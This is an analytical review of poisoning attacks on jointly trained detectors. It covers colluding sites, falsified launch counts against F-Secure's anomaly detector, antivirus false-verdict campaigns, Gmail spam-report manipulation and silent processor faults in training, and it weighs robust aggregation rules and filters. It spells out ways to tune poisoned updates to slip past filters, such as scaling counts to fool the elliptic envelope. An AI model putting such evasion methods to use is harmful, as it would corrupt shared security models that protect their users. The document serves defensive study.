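Suppose three of ten sites collude by starting from the honest average and shifting every parameter by 0.005 in agreed directions. Their updates are only 5 away from the honest average and about 11 away from an honest update, so a distance-based filter would rate them as more typical than the honest ones.

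The three sites move each parameter of the plain average by 0.0015 per round, always in the same direction, which adds up to 0.15 over 100 rounds. The random differences among the seven honest sites partly cancel out, and would typically move a parameter by only about 0.026 over the same period. Honest sites may correct the shift if it conflicts with their own records, but they are less likely to do so for rare or new traffic. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) shows that small changes can be enough to circumvent defences.

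An attacker who knows the rule can also test false updates in advance. He chooses a harmful direction, estimates the honest updates, and runs the rule on his own computer. If the rule rejects his update, he shrinks it and tries again until he finds the largest one the rule accepts. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr developed optimised attacks of this type in 2021. A year earlier, Fang and colleagues found that attackers could substantially weaken robust rules on several real data sets, in what Soomro and colleagues call the first systematic study of model poisoning against such rules.

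The intrusion-detection tests differ in how much the attacker can adapt. Nguyen and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the detection system and its parameters. The attacker could not write updates directly, but could still defeat clustering by choosing how much malware traffic to send.

Soomro and colleagues write in their summary that auditing detects adaptive attacks, but their threat model excludes collusion and sophisticated adaptive attacks. One of their checks looks for sudden changes in a site's behaviour. It would miss a site that sent mildly poisoned updates from the first round, and it might flag an honest site that had just installed new equipment.

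Alkazaz tested FedSecure against false labels, a backdoor and random noise, but not against an attacker who tuned updates to get past its filter. Alkazaz acknowledges that attackers might escape detection if they work together, increase the poisoning slowly or imitate honest updates. The results therefore show how well FedSecure handles careless or uninformed attackers, but provide little evidence about informed ones.

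### How many sites an attacker can control

Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in 2022 that simple defences are enough when an attacker controls very few of many clients. This is plausible for a large population of phones. If an attacker controls 100 out of 100,000 phones and the aggregator chooses 50 at random for each round, about 95 per cent of rounds include no malicious phone.

If the aggregator limits the length of each update to c and weights updates equally, a malicious phone that takes part in a round moves the average by at most c/50. Averaged over many rounds, the malicious phones can move it by about c/1,000 per round, and honest phones have many chances to repair the damage. Under those conditions, a complicated filter might discard more honest information than the attacker could corrupt.

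In a consortium of ten companies, even one malicious member makes up 10 per cent of the participants, a hundred times the share for the phones. When all members take part in every round, the malicious one can move the average by c/10 each time. Its share is also above the 5 per cent beyond which the household attack succeeded completely.

The argument about small shares can also fail in a large group if malware spreads by itself, as in the camera outbreak described earlier.

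FedSecure's aggregator also combined ten updates per round, so its test is closer to a small consortium than the total of 100 sites suggests. But it drew a different ten sites each round, so with 10 per cent of sites malicious, about a third of rounds would include no malicious site. In a fixed group of ten companies, a malicious member would be present in every round.

A small consortium has some advantages. Its members know one another, so an attacker cannot easily join under several names. There are few enough of them to test every model on every network, and they could run a shared laboratory to produce trusted records of normal traffic and known attacks. An engineer can also call a company whose update looks strange and ask whether anything has changed.

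That last step matters because automatic rejection is harmful in a small group. Suppose a filter has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting each honest update, independently of the others. With nine honest companies, it would discard at least one honest update in about 37 per cent of rounds. In practice, it would probably keep wrongly rejecting updates from the company with the most unusual network, whose records no other member can replace.

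## A field test on process records from thousands of machines

In 2020, researchers at the security company F-Secure tested defences on daily records from thousands of real machines that trained one anomaly detector together, as part of SHERPA, an EU project on how AI and data analysis affect ethics and human rights. Most tests of defences instead divide one data set among simulated sites. The researchers had no examples of real poisoning, so they simulated attacks by altering some of the machines' contributions. Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko (2020) report in *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems* that five malicious machines among 3,149 could defeat combining rules that in theory work even when almost half the machines are malicious.

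### Scoring program launches

The detector monitors programs that launch other programs, as when a web browser opens a PDF reader. In *A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment*, Patel (2021) explains that the most reliable sign of an attack is a common program launching another common program that it rarely launches. Microsoft Word launches many programs, and many programs launch the Windows command prompt, but Word hardly ever launches the command prompt. When it does, someone has probably opened a malicious document.

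Each machine counts how often each program launched each other program and sends its counts to the aggregator, which adds them up. The score for program A launching program B is

score = (j/t) / ((a/t) × (b/t)) = jt/(ab).

Here j is the number of times A launched B, a is the number of times A launched anything, b is the number of times anything launched B, and t is the total number of launches. The full formula also adds smoothing constants to the counts.

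Suppose the machines record a million launches. Word launches another program in 10,000 of them, and the command prompt is the program launched in 20,000. If the two were unrelated, Word would launch the command prompt about 200 times. If it does so only twice, the score is 2/200, or 0.01. A rare installer that launches a rare program gets a high score, because very few such launches would be expected by chance. The detector can therefore ignore most software updates.

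The aggregator sorts the launches into ten anomaly categories by score. Category 1 contains the 90 per cent of launches with the highest scores, category 2 the next 9 per cent, and category 3 the next 0.9 per cent. The pattern continues up to category 10, which contains the lowest-scoring billionth. A launch in category 6 is among the ten most suspicious in a million.

### Three ways to falsify the counts

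An attacker who plans to launch the command prompt from Word can report false launches of this kind in advance. In the example, 204 false launches would raise the score from 0.01 to 1.

Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal (2020), in *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training*, tested this attack with one malicious machine among 247. The attacker used the latest shared model to calculate how many false launches it needed. The exact number worked only about half the time because the honest machines' counts changed before the next model, but adding 20 per cent made the attack work every time.

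The threshold attack described earlier instead adds many rare launches unrelated to the planned pair. In one test, 9,047 invented launches, about a tenth of the number an average machine reported in a day, made the planned pair look two categories less suspicious.

The third attack uses negative counts. If a machine reports that Word launched other programs −9,000 times, Word's total in the example falls from 10,000 to 1,000 and the score rises about tenfold. This worked in 70 to 80 per cent of tests, although it sometimes overshot and produced a negative score, which put the pair in the most suspicious category. The aggregator can stop the attack completely by rejecting any contribution with a negative count. The other two attacks use positive counts and pass this check.

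### One malicious machine, then five

The main test used contributions from 3,149 machines on one day in September 2020. The attacker had the previous day's shared model and tried to move five program pairs from category 6 or 7 to category 1. When the aggregator simply added up the counts, one malicious machine moved four of the pairs to category 1 and the fifth to category 2.

Marchal and colleagues then tried three robust rules: the median, a trimmed mean, and weight normalisation, which scales each machine's counts to sum to 1. Their trimmed mean cut only the largest counts, because most machines report nothing for most pairs. Against one malicious machine, only the median and a 50 per cent trim protected all five pairs. The table shows each pair's category under the median.

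| Program pair | Honest machines reporting it | No attack | One malicious machine | Five malicious machines | Ten malicious machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cmd.exe launches cabarc.exe | 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| services.exe launches check_mk_agent.exe | 2 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| KAPS.exe launches conhost.exe | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Teams.exe launches OUTLOOK.EXE | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| ngentask.exe launches WerFault.exe | 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

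Five malicious machines, about 0.16 per cent of the contributors, moved every pair to category 1 or 2 under every rule, except that the median and the 50 per cent trim still protected the Teams pair. With ten malicious machines, those two rules failed to protect any of the five pairs.

Smaller trims failed even against one malicious machine because there were so few reports to cut. A pair with two honest reports and one false one has three reports, and 30 per cent of three is 0.9, so the trim cuts nothing if the aggregator rounds down. This explains why the 30 per cent trim failed for the two pairs with one or two honest reports and protected the other three. A 10 per cent trim cut nothing from any of the five pairs.

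The threshold attack needed only one machine to get past the median. Most of the invented pairs appeared in no other machine's records, so the median report for those pairs was the attacker's number. All five target pairs fell to category 4, a smaller effect than the direct attack had, but no robust rule fully prevented it.

### Why a tiny minority can be a majority

The median protects a count only if honest machines outnumber malicious ones among those that report that event. Suppose four honest machines report counts of 3, 4, 5 and 6 for the KAPS pair. If one malicious machine reports 20,000, the median of the five counts is 5. If five malicious machines report 20,000, the median of the nine counts is 20,000. The other 3,140 machines don't affect the median because they have never recorded the pair.

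If the aggregator treated a missing report as a zero, nearly all of the 3,149 numbers would be zero, and their median would be zero whatever the five malicious machines sent. But the median would also erase most of what the detector had learned about rare, harmless launches, because most pairs in the data came from fewer than ten machines.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective*, describe the same problem in systems that recommend products or games. Each user's device sends updates only for items the user has interacted with, so the aggregator has to combine the updates for each item separately. If m devices are malicious and the combining rule has a breakdown point of α, the attacker can take over any item with up to

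m(1 − α)/α

honest updates. For the median, α is one half and the limit is m. A rule with a breakdown point of a quarter would lose every item with up to 3m honest updates.

In a data set from the games platform Steam, 97 per cent of items had fewer than 200 interactions. An attacker with 5 per cent of the devices could send up to 197 false updates for each item, enough to outnumber the honest updates for nearly all of these items. Zhang and colleagues used recorded data rather than a deployed system, but their analysis supports F-Secure's explanation of why robust rules failed.

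Adding machines does not by itself solve the problem. If the group grew from 3,149 machines to 40,000 and a pair stayed equally rare, the number of honest machines reporting it would rise from five to about 64. The attacker would need more machines, but still only about 0.16 per cent of the total. Marchal and colleagues note that an attacker could take over existing machines or buy licences for new ones. Identity checks stop an attacker from adding fake machines for free, but not from paying for them.

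### Two filters that discard whole contributions

A filter can judge a machine by its whole contribution, even if no other machine reports the pair under attack. Simple distance checks worked badly because honest machines differed so much. A filter that rejected contributions far from the shared model would have discarded many honest ones. In the earlier group of 247 machines, one reported 5.6 million launches in a day, a quarter of the total, while the average was about 91,000.

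Comparing each machine with its own past was more promising. Kirichenko and colleagues found that it could expose large attacks but had trouble with those that added only a few hundred launches. In the later study, the researchers thought keeping a history for every machine would take too many resources.

They therefore tested two filters that compare machines with one another or with a model of normal contributions. Shen, Tople and Saxena (2016) designed the first, AUROR, for neural networks.

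1. For each number that the sites send, the aggregator divides the sites into two clusters.
2. If the centres of the two clusters are far apart, it treats that number as informative.
3. For each informative number, it marks the sites in the smaller cluster as suspicious.
4. It discards any site that it has marked often enough.

In one test, 30 users trained a classifier together on handwritten digits. AUROR found all the malicious users when they made up 10 to 30 per cent of the group, and the classifier's accuracy was at most 3 percentage points lower than without an attack.

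AUROR works reliably only when the share of malicious sites is above a minimum that depends on the data. Shen and colleagues argue that an attacker who stays below this minimum can do little harm. In their digit tests without a defence, the attacks' average success rate was 96 per cent when 30 per cent of users were malicious and 65 per cent when 10 per cent were. The argument fails for rare program launches, because 0.16 per cent of machines can be enough to do harm. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, notes that AUROR was built for sites with similar data.

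Marchal and colleagues designed the second filter, the elliptic envelope, for this detector. It uses 18 features, two for each of the categories from 2 to 10. The first is the share of a machine's launches that fall in the category, which exposes many small counts for different pairs. The second is the share that come from the category's most frequent pair, which exposes a large count for one pair.

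The envelope learns a boundary around the features of contributions presumed to be honest and rejects anything outside it. The boundary is the 18-dimensional equivalent of an ellipse, and the method assumes that honest values follow a bell curve. A setting called contamination sets the share of training contributions that may lie outside the boundary. A higher value makes the filter stricter.

Poisoning strongly affected the features. In one example, the researchers added 1,630 false launches of a category 6 pair to each of 500 contributions. The most frequent category 6 pair's share of a machine's launches rose from typically about 0.001 per cent to between 1 and 10 per cent.

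The researchers considered two other methods for learning the boundary. A one-class support vector machine did slightly better than the envelope in a small test, but they preferred the envelope, which is simpler. An isolation forest, which judges how easily random splits can separate a contribution from the others, was too sensitive to its settings. With 100 trees, halving its contamination setting lowered the share of poisoned contributions it caught from 100 to 82.5 per cent.

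### Detection and lost information

When the direct attack came from 50 machines, the envelope caught all 50 for four of the pairs and 49 for the fifth. AUROR caught 47, 38, 14, 8 and 7, depending on the pair. Both filters had the same 18 features, so the difference came from how they used them. Spreading the false launches over 50 machines made each machine's contribution look more ordinary, and AUROR's clusters no longer separated the malicious contributions well from the rest.

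Missing one machine matters less when the attack is spread across many. Patel points out that in an attack using 50 machines, each carries only 2 per cent of the false launches the attacker needs. If the whole attack comes from one machine, it succeeds when that machine is missed.

To measure how much each defence changes the shared model when there is no attack, Marchal and colleagues built the model with each defence and compared it with the original summed model. They averaged the change in category over every pair that was in category 1 or 2 in either model.

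| Defence | Honest contributions discarded | Average shift in category |
|---|---|---|
| Weight normalisation with 10% trim | None | 0.75 |
| Median | None | 0.92 |
| 30% trim | None | 0.96 |
| 50% trim | None | 1.13 |
| AUROR | 568 of 3,149 | 0.26 |
| Elliptic envelope | 241 of 3,149 | 0.14 |

The robust rules changed the model more than the filters did, although they discarded no whole contributions. The median and the 50 per cent trim, which protected best among these rules, moved some pairs by as many as five categories. The defence by itself could shift a pair from category 6 to category 1, which is the change an attacker wants.

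The comparison somewhat favours the filters. They still use the original sum for the machines they keep, so their models resemble the original. F-Secure had tuned and tested the original model, so it is a reasonable reference, but a shift away from it does not directly measure missed attacks or false alarms.

### Three months in use

F-Secure then added the envelope to an experimental version of the detector that combined more than 40,000 contributions a day. The researchers trained the filter on over 250,000 contributions from one week in June 2020 and ran it from 5 July to 5 October without retraining.

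The filter discarded between 0.05 and 0.2 per cent of contributions each day, or about 20 to 80 machines. The discarded contributions contained between 0.02 and 0.15 per cent of all launches. These rates fluctuated more during the summer holidays but did not trend up or down, even though the software on the machines kept changing. The researchers say that retraining the filter infrequently also gives an attacker fewer chances to poison it.

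Most of the machines whose contributions the filter discarded had this happen only once. A few dozen had 10 to 45 contributions discarded over the 93 days. The researchers investigated 20 of these repeatedly flagged machines and found:

- five servers that ran repeated maintenance tasks
- four machines with rare but harmless software that launched many programs
- three machines on which the monitoring software was new
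- three machines where someone was installing, updating or troubleshooting software
- two machines undergoing penetration tests, in which security staff imitate attackers
- one machine whose user did unusual work, such as analysing malware
- one faulty machine that launched the same program over and over
- one machine with nothing unusual.

The faulty machine is a real example of a site that keeps reporting after it malfunctions. Its counts may well have been accurate, since it did launch the program repeatedly. The penetration tests and the malware analysis probably produced accurate counts too, but accepting them could have led the detector to classify attack tools as normal.

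Another 15 machines were unusual for legitimate reasons. Marchal and colleagues argue that leaving out such behaviour can make the detector stricter but causes some false alarms on those machines. They suggest exceptions or separate models for groups such as servers.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

The deployment shows how often the filter discards honest contributions, but not how well it stops attacks, because the researchers knew of no attack during those three months. They tested detection separately, with different settings.

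| Test | Setting 0.05 | Setting 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attack, 1,000 poisoned contributions per pair | Caught all | No result reported |
| Threshold attack, 1,000 poisoned contributions per pair | No result reported | Caught all |
| Honest contributions discarded in a week of data | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Three-month deployment | Not used | 0.05–0.2% a day |

The low discard rate in the deployment therefore comes from a looser setting of the filter than the near-perfect detection of the direct attack. At the stricter setting's rate of 6.1 per cent, the filter would discard about 2,400 of 40,000 contributions a day. The looser setting may still work well against the direct attack. In the small test used to choose a method, it caught 4,477 of 4,500 poisoned contributions from nine simulated attacks. But the researchers did not report how well it would work when 50 machines share the work of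 an attack, which makes each poisoned contribution harder to detect.

The tests with 1,000 poisoned contributions also make the filter's warnings look more reliable than they would be in practice. In the direct-attack tests, about 86 per cent of the contributions that the envelope flagged were poisoned, but so were nearly a third of all contributions. If only one contribution were poisoned and the filter also discarded 241 honest ones, a warning would be correct about 0.4 per cent of the time, so an operator could not treat each warning as evidence of an attacker.

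AUROR's false-positive figures are hard to reconcile. Marchal and colleagues report a rate of 0.3 per cent on 18,736 contributions from one week, or about 56 contributions. But AUROR discarded 568 of the 3,149 contributions from a single day in that week, or 18 per cent. Its precision in the detection tests also implies a false-positive rate of roughly 18 per cent. AUROR's clusters depend on which contributions it receives together, so a few extreme ones in the larger set may have formed a small cluster of their own. The 0.3 per cent figure could also be an error.

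The same team designed the attacks and the envelope, and chose the envelope's features after studying what those attacks changed. This is a sensible way to build a defence, but it makes the envelope's success against the same attacks less surprising. The main tests also covered only five program pairs. The researchers hope the envelope will catch other attacks too, and it might, because it learns only from contributions presumed honest.

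No attacker in the study adapted to the envelope. Its features are shares of a machine's own launches, so an attacker could multiply all the ordinary counts in a contribution by ten without changing any share. False launches added afterwards would then make up only about a tenth of their previous share. The aggregator could limit the total launches it accepts from each machine, but a strict limit would also exclude honest machines like the one that reported 5.6 million in a day.

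## Corrupted contributions recorded in deployed systems

F-Secure's researchers simulated attacks because they knew of no real ones on their detector. Other companies have recorded real attacks on the data their security products learn from, and data-centre operators have measured how often processors return wrong results without any sign of a fault. These records show how false contributions enter working systems and how people find them, although none concerns federated learning.

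### Copied verdicts on harmless files

Antivirus companies exchange suspicious files and verdicts on them. Many use VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that scans submitted files with many companies' products and shares the results. Sharing helps companies keep up with new malware, but a company that copies a rival's verdicts also copies any mistakes in them.

*On the way to better testing*, a Securelist post by the Russian company Kaspersky Lab, describes the company's 2010 test of whether false detections spread between antivirus companies. Staff created 20 harmless files, made Kaspersky's own product flag ten of them, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal over several days. After ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging the ten files. A German computer magazine had tried the same thing with one file the year before, and more than 20 scanners flagged it some months later.

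Product tests encouraged the copying. Testing laboratories could not examine every file in their collections, so they often relied on what other products had flagged. A product could then get a lower score for correctly ignoring a harmless file that others had flagged.

Copying probably does not explain every false verdict. Kaspersky thought some came from other products' broad rules for spotting suspicious files. WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), from Kaspersky's rival ESET, points out that several companies flagged only one or two of the files. Kaspersky published no count for the ten files it had not flagged. That count would have helped separate copying from other causes.

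Another Russian company, Dr.Web, ran a similar test. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company sent slightly modified harmless files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were harmless. Seven products flagged them at first, and about half of all products did a week later. Dr.Web itself never flagged the files.

Copying weakens any rule that counts votes. Suppose a company blocks a file once ten others have flagged it. If those ten judge independently, the company blocks a harmless file only when all ten are wrong, but if nine of them copy the tenth, one false verdict is enough. A shared detector has the same weakness if honest sites copy each other's reports instead of computing their own.

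### Altered files and an unidentified attacker

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began to flag harmless files, which affected hundreds of thousands of customers. Jia and Batchelder (2013), who worked at Microsoft, traced the errors to hundreds of files that had entered its systems the day before. These were harmless programs that someone had altered to look like malware. Microsoft's automated system learned from them to flag code that the original programs also contained.

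Customers' complaints exposed the problem. Batchelder told Reuters that many customers called because the antivirus software had blocked printer software, and that he needed about six hours to find the cause. Microsoft corrected the errors within eight hours.

The attack continued in other forms. Batchelder and Jia (2013), in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, counted about 300 altered programs between 6 March and 12 April, and about 2,000 junk files between late April and October. Many companies flagged these files and passed them on to others. Two of the files reached the collection that the laboratory AV-Test used to evaluate antivirus products that August, so the same false contributions could corrupt both a detector and the test meant to check it.

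Other companies had similar problems. According to Reuters, Avast found many altered network drivers, and AVG received waves of bad samples about four times a year for roughly four years. Kaspersky said that someone had also tricked it, in November 2012, into flagging files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the games platform Steam.

Menn (2015), in *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*, reported for Reuters that two former Kaspersky employees had accused the company of such attacks. They alleged that, for more than ten years, Kaspersky had tricked Microsoft, AVG, Avast and others into flagging harmless files. They said staff studied rivals' detection software, altered common programs to look infected, and sent them to VirusTotal anonymously. They also alleged that the company's co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish rivals he thought were copying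 his product.

Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the allegations "meritless and simply false". It acknowledged the 2010 test but described it as a single public experiment with harmless files that would not cause false alarms for customers.

The attacks are well documented, because several victims described them and Microsoft published details, but the evidence against Kaspersky is much weaker. Both former employees were anonymous and declined to describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the printer incident. Avast's chief operating officer suspected malware writers who wanted to have fun at the industry's expense.

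Reuters later reported on emails from 2009 in which Eugene Kaspersky apparently proposed "rubbing out" AVG, but the emails did not confirm that anyone had attacked it. Kaspersky Lab (2015) replied that the emails might not be legitimate. Sharov also doubted the allegation, arguing that such an attack works only against companies that do not check files properly themselves.

Microsoft improved its defences without needing to identify the culprit. It began to detect altered harmless programs automatically and stopped giving companies credit for detections, which removed one reason to flag files carelessly. It also wanted companies that share samples to attest to each sample's origin. This would help stop an anonymous submission from gaining credibility as companies passed it on, though it would not prove that a file was malicious.

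### False reports to Gmail's spam filter

Gmail users can mark a message as spam or mark one in the spam folder as legitimate. The filter learns from these reports, so a spammer with many accounts can carry out the label flipping described earlier by reporting his own messages as legitimate.

*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to skew Google's spam filter. Google recorded at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein works at Google, so the account is first-hand, and it includes a chart of the user reports. It gives no figures for how many accounts took part or how much spam reached users as a result, so it establishes that the attacks happened but not that they worked.

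Bursztein recommends that no small group of users or internet addresses should supply a large share of the training data. Suppose 10,000 honest users each send one report, while a spammer sends 1,000 reports from each of 100 accounts. The spammer then supplies 91 per cent of the reports. If the operator counts at most five reports per account, the spammer's share falls to less than 5 per cent, and he would need 20,000 accounts to regain his original share.

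Bursztein notes, however, that limits on each account have encouraged a black market in accounts and internet addresses, so a cap makes this attack more expensive but doesn't rule it out. He also recommends comparing each new filter with the previous one on the same messages, and releasing it only if it correctly classifies a curated set of attacks and normal messages.

Attackers also use false reports to harm other people. In 2017, a group from the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push CNN's app down the app-store rankings. Bursztein warns against punishing whoever seems to benefit from false reports, because attackers sometimes boost innocent people's content to avoid detection. An aggregator that finds a poisoned update has a similar problem, since the site that sent it may be a victim.

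### Processors that return wrong results

A contribution can also be wrong by accident. In silent data corruption, a computer produces a wrong result without reporting an error. A common cause is a small manufacturing defect in the processor that affects only certain calculations.

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a case at Facebook, now Meta, in which files were disappearing from a database after a system decompressed them. The system calculated each file's size before writing it, and one machine sometimes calculated a size of zero, so the system skipped the file.

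The engineers eventually traced the fault to core 59, one of the processor's calculating units. It gave the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0, when the correct answer is 156, but it calculated 1.1⁵² correctly. The machine's logs and health checks showed no sign of the fault. The engineers found it only because files were missing and several teams recorded what each machine did at every step.

Facebook tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of faulty processors, or very roughly one in a thousand. Slashdot's *How Reliable Are Modern CPUs?*, citing The Register, reports that Google's researchers estimated a similar rate that year, a few faulty cores per several thousand machines.

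Google published more precise figures in *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), which estimates that about 1,000 chips per million cause silent corruption. Across 11 types of computing platform, the rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million. These are minimum rates, because the tests miss some faulty chips. The newest platforms did not have clearly lower rates than the oldest.

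A faulty chip fails only intermittently. Mitra and colleagues put checks into thousands of machine-learning training jobs, covering 1 per cent of their running time. The median defective chip produced 916,000 wrong results per billion hours of checked time, or about one every 45 days. A short test before a site joins a group could easily miss such a chip.

For one Google server platform, testing before use found only 12 per cent of the machines with defective chips. Later tests found another 29 per cent, and monitoring for suspicious events found 49 per cent. The remaining 10 per cent were found only because important software checked its own results. When Google returned selected chips to their manufacturers, the manufacturers could not reproduce the problem in 36 per cent of cases.

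### Why an honest operator's site can send false values

According to the abstract of *Cores that don't count* (2021), on Google Research's *Rama Govindaraju* page, most system software relies on processors stopping when they fail, but some processors keep running and return wrong results. A site with such a processor has a non-fail-silent fault, because it can keep taking part and send wrong values on time even if its operator is honest and its training records are accurate.

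A site with a faulty processor, unlike one that only has corrupted records, can send an update that no set of records would produce. It can also miscount its records. If the processor miscalculated the count as zero, as core 59 did with file sizes, federated averaging would give the site's update no weight, and the site's operator might never know.

Signatures and attested hardware do not stop a site from submitting a wrongly computed update, because the site would validly sign it and the attestation would correctly show that the agreed program had run. Repeating the calculation on the same core may not help either. Slashdot describes a Google core that encrypted data wrongly, so that only that core could decrypt it. A check on the same core would have missed the error, but a check on another processor would have caught it immediately.

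The risk depends on how many chips each site uses. If ten sites each train on one chip, and one chip in a thousand is faulty, the chance that at least one site has a faulty chip is about 1 per cent. If each site uses 100 chips, the chance rises to about 63 per cent. Duplicating every calculation would catch most errors, but Mitra and colleagues warn that this takes a great deal of energy and time.

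### Faults in large training runs

Companies train large language models on thousands of processors. Each processor calculates part of an update, and software then combines the parts. One faulty processor can therefore affect the whole model, as one faulty site can affect a shared detector.

*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) attributes to Meta the estimate that large training runs should expect a silent corruption event every one to two weeks. This is a second-hand forecast, not a count from a particular run. The same paper reports that Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. At the forecast rate, a run of that length would have between four and eight silent events, so visible failures would be at least 50 times as common. Silent events need more attention than their frequency alone would justify because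 they do not stop the run.

Google's figures imply a much higher rate. If one in a thousand of the run's 16,384 chips were faulty and each produced a wrong result every 45 days, the run would have a wrong result about every three days. This estimate is rough because it treats the median faulty chip as typical and assumes that nobody removes faulty chips.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) studied faulty machines flagged in a production fleet. It explains that the defects usually cause errors only under certain conditions or after enough stress, so a machine can work correctly for a long time before corrupting training.

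Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that some faults resemble harmless numerical noise, while others briefly increase the model's error or permanently change its parameters. A fault can also produce a NaN, a marker for an invalid number, which spreads through later calculations. If one site's update contained a NaN, a plain average would contain one too. An aggregator can easily reject a NaN, but a plausible wrong number is harder to recognise.

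*TrainSDC* (2026) measured how well one method detects deliberately inserted faults. The method repeats part of the calculation and checks the rest for unusual changes. If it finds a problem, it repeats the training step before the model changes. The table shows the share of faults it detected in two small language models.

| Number of values corrupted | Llama 3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 41% |
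| 1,000 | 84% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 86% | 78% |

The method raised only one false alarm in 1,628 steps without faults, but it missed more than half of the smallest faults. The faults were artificial, so these rates do not show how often real ones occur. Altenbernd and colleagues also found that repeating the latest step effectively limits the damage. A group of companies could do the same if each site kept its records and settings for the round until the aggregator accepted its update.

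### Swift's fraud-detection trials

Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, has tested a fraud detector that banks train together. The aim is to find fraud that a single bank cannot recognise from its own payments. Swift initially brought together ten institutions, including BNY Mellon, Deutsche Bank, DNB, HSBC, Intesa Sanpaolo and Standard Bank.

The banks use federated learning, and Swift manages the server that combines their updates, according to Finextra's *Google Cloud joins with Swift in fight against fraud*. PYMNTS's *Google Cloud and Swift Partner on AI Model Training* lists secure aggregation and a shared anomaly-detection model among the components. Google Cloud says the system also uses confidential computing, which processes data in protected hardware.

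In September 2025, Swift reported results from trials with thirteen institutions, including ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo. In a test on 10 million artificial transactions, the jointly trained model was twice as effective at detecting known fraud as a model trained on a single data set, according to FinTech Global's *Swift AI tests double fraud detection success* (2025).

The result supports joint training, but it is hard to interpret without the detection rates and the number of false alarms. A detector would be twice as effective if it went from catching 10 per cent of frauds to 20 per cent, or from 45 to 90 per cent. Artificial transactions may be easier to classify than real ones, and a test on known fraud does not show how well the model detects new kinds.

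In their published statements, the banks emphasise the benefits of working together. ANZ's David Buckthought expects stronger protection against fraud, and BNY's Isabel Schmidt calls security paramount in cross-border payments. The design mainly protects the banks' records from one another and from outsiders. The comparison with a single data set does not measure what would happen if a bank sent false updates.

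In principle, a group of 13 banks could tolerate up to six members sending false values if a trusted aggregator receives every report on time, or up to four if it has to proceed without slow ones. Both limits require a suitable rule for combining the reports, and the honest banks' reports must be similar. If secure aggregation shows Swift only the sum of the updates, Swift cannot take a median or look for a bank with unusual updates without additional checks. Swift does have an important advantage over an open service such as VirusTotal because it knows who its members are, so a bank that sent false updates could face consequences if the others found out.

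### Poisoning that leaves no record

These cases do not show how often poisoning goes undetected. Customers complain about false alarms, as they did when Microsoft blocked printer software. An attacker who makes a detector ignore malware causes no such complaints, and if someone later finds the malware, the detector's failure may look like an ordinary mistake.

Batchelder and Jia searched three months of data for signs that someone had used Microsoft's antivirus software against a chosen victim. They found six suspicious events but could not establish that any was an attack.

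The absence of reported cases is also weak evidence that no poisoning has occurred. Suppose ten groups each run a shared detector for a year, and each has a 10 per cent chance of noticing if its detector is poisoned. If attackers poisoned all ten, there would still be a 35 per cent chance that no group noticed.

Researchers can estimate the rate of faulty processors by running calculations with known answers on many machines, but an aggregator has no known answers for a site's private records. In the recorded attacks, the antivirus companies shared files and verdicts, and Google trained Gmail's filter on reports from its own users. Neither system was a detector that several organisations trained together, so these attacks are not evidence of whether a member has ever poisoned one.
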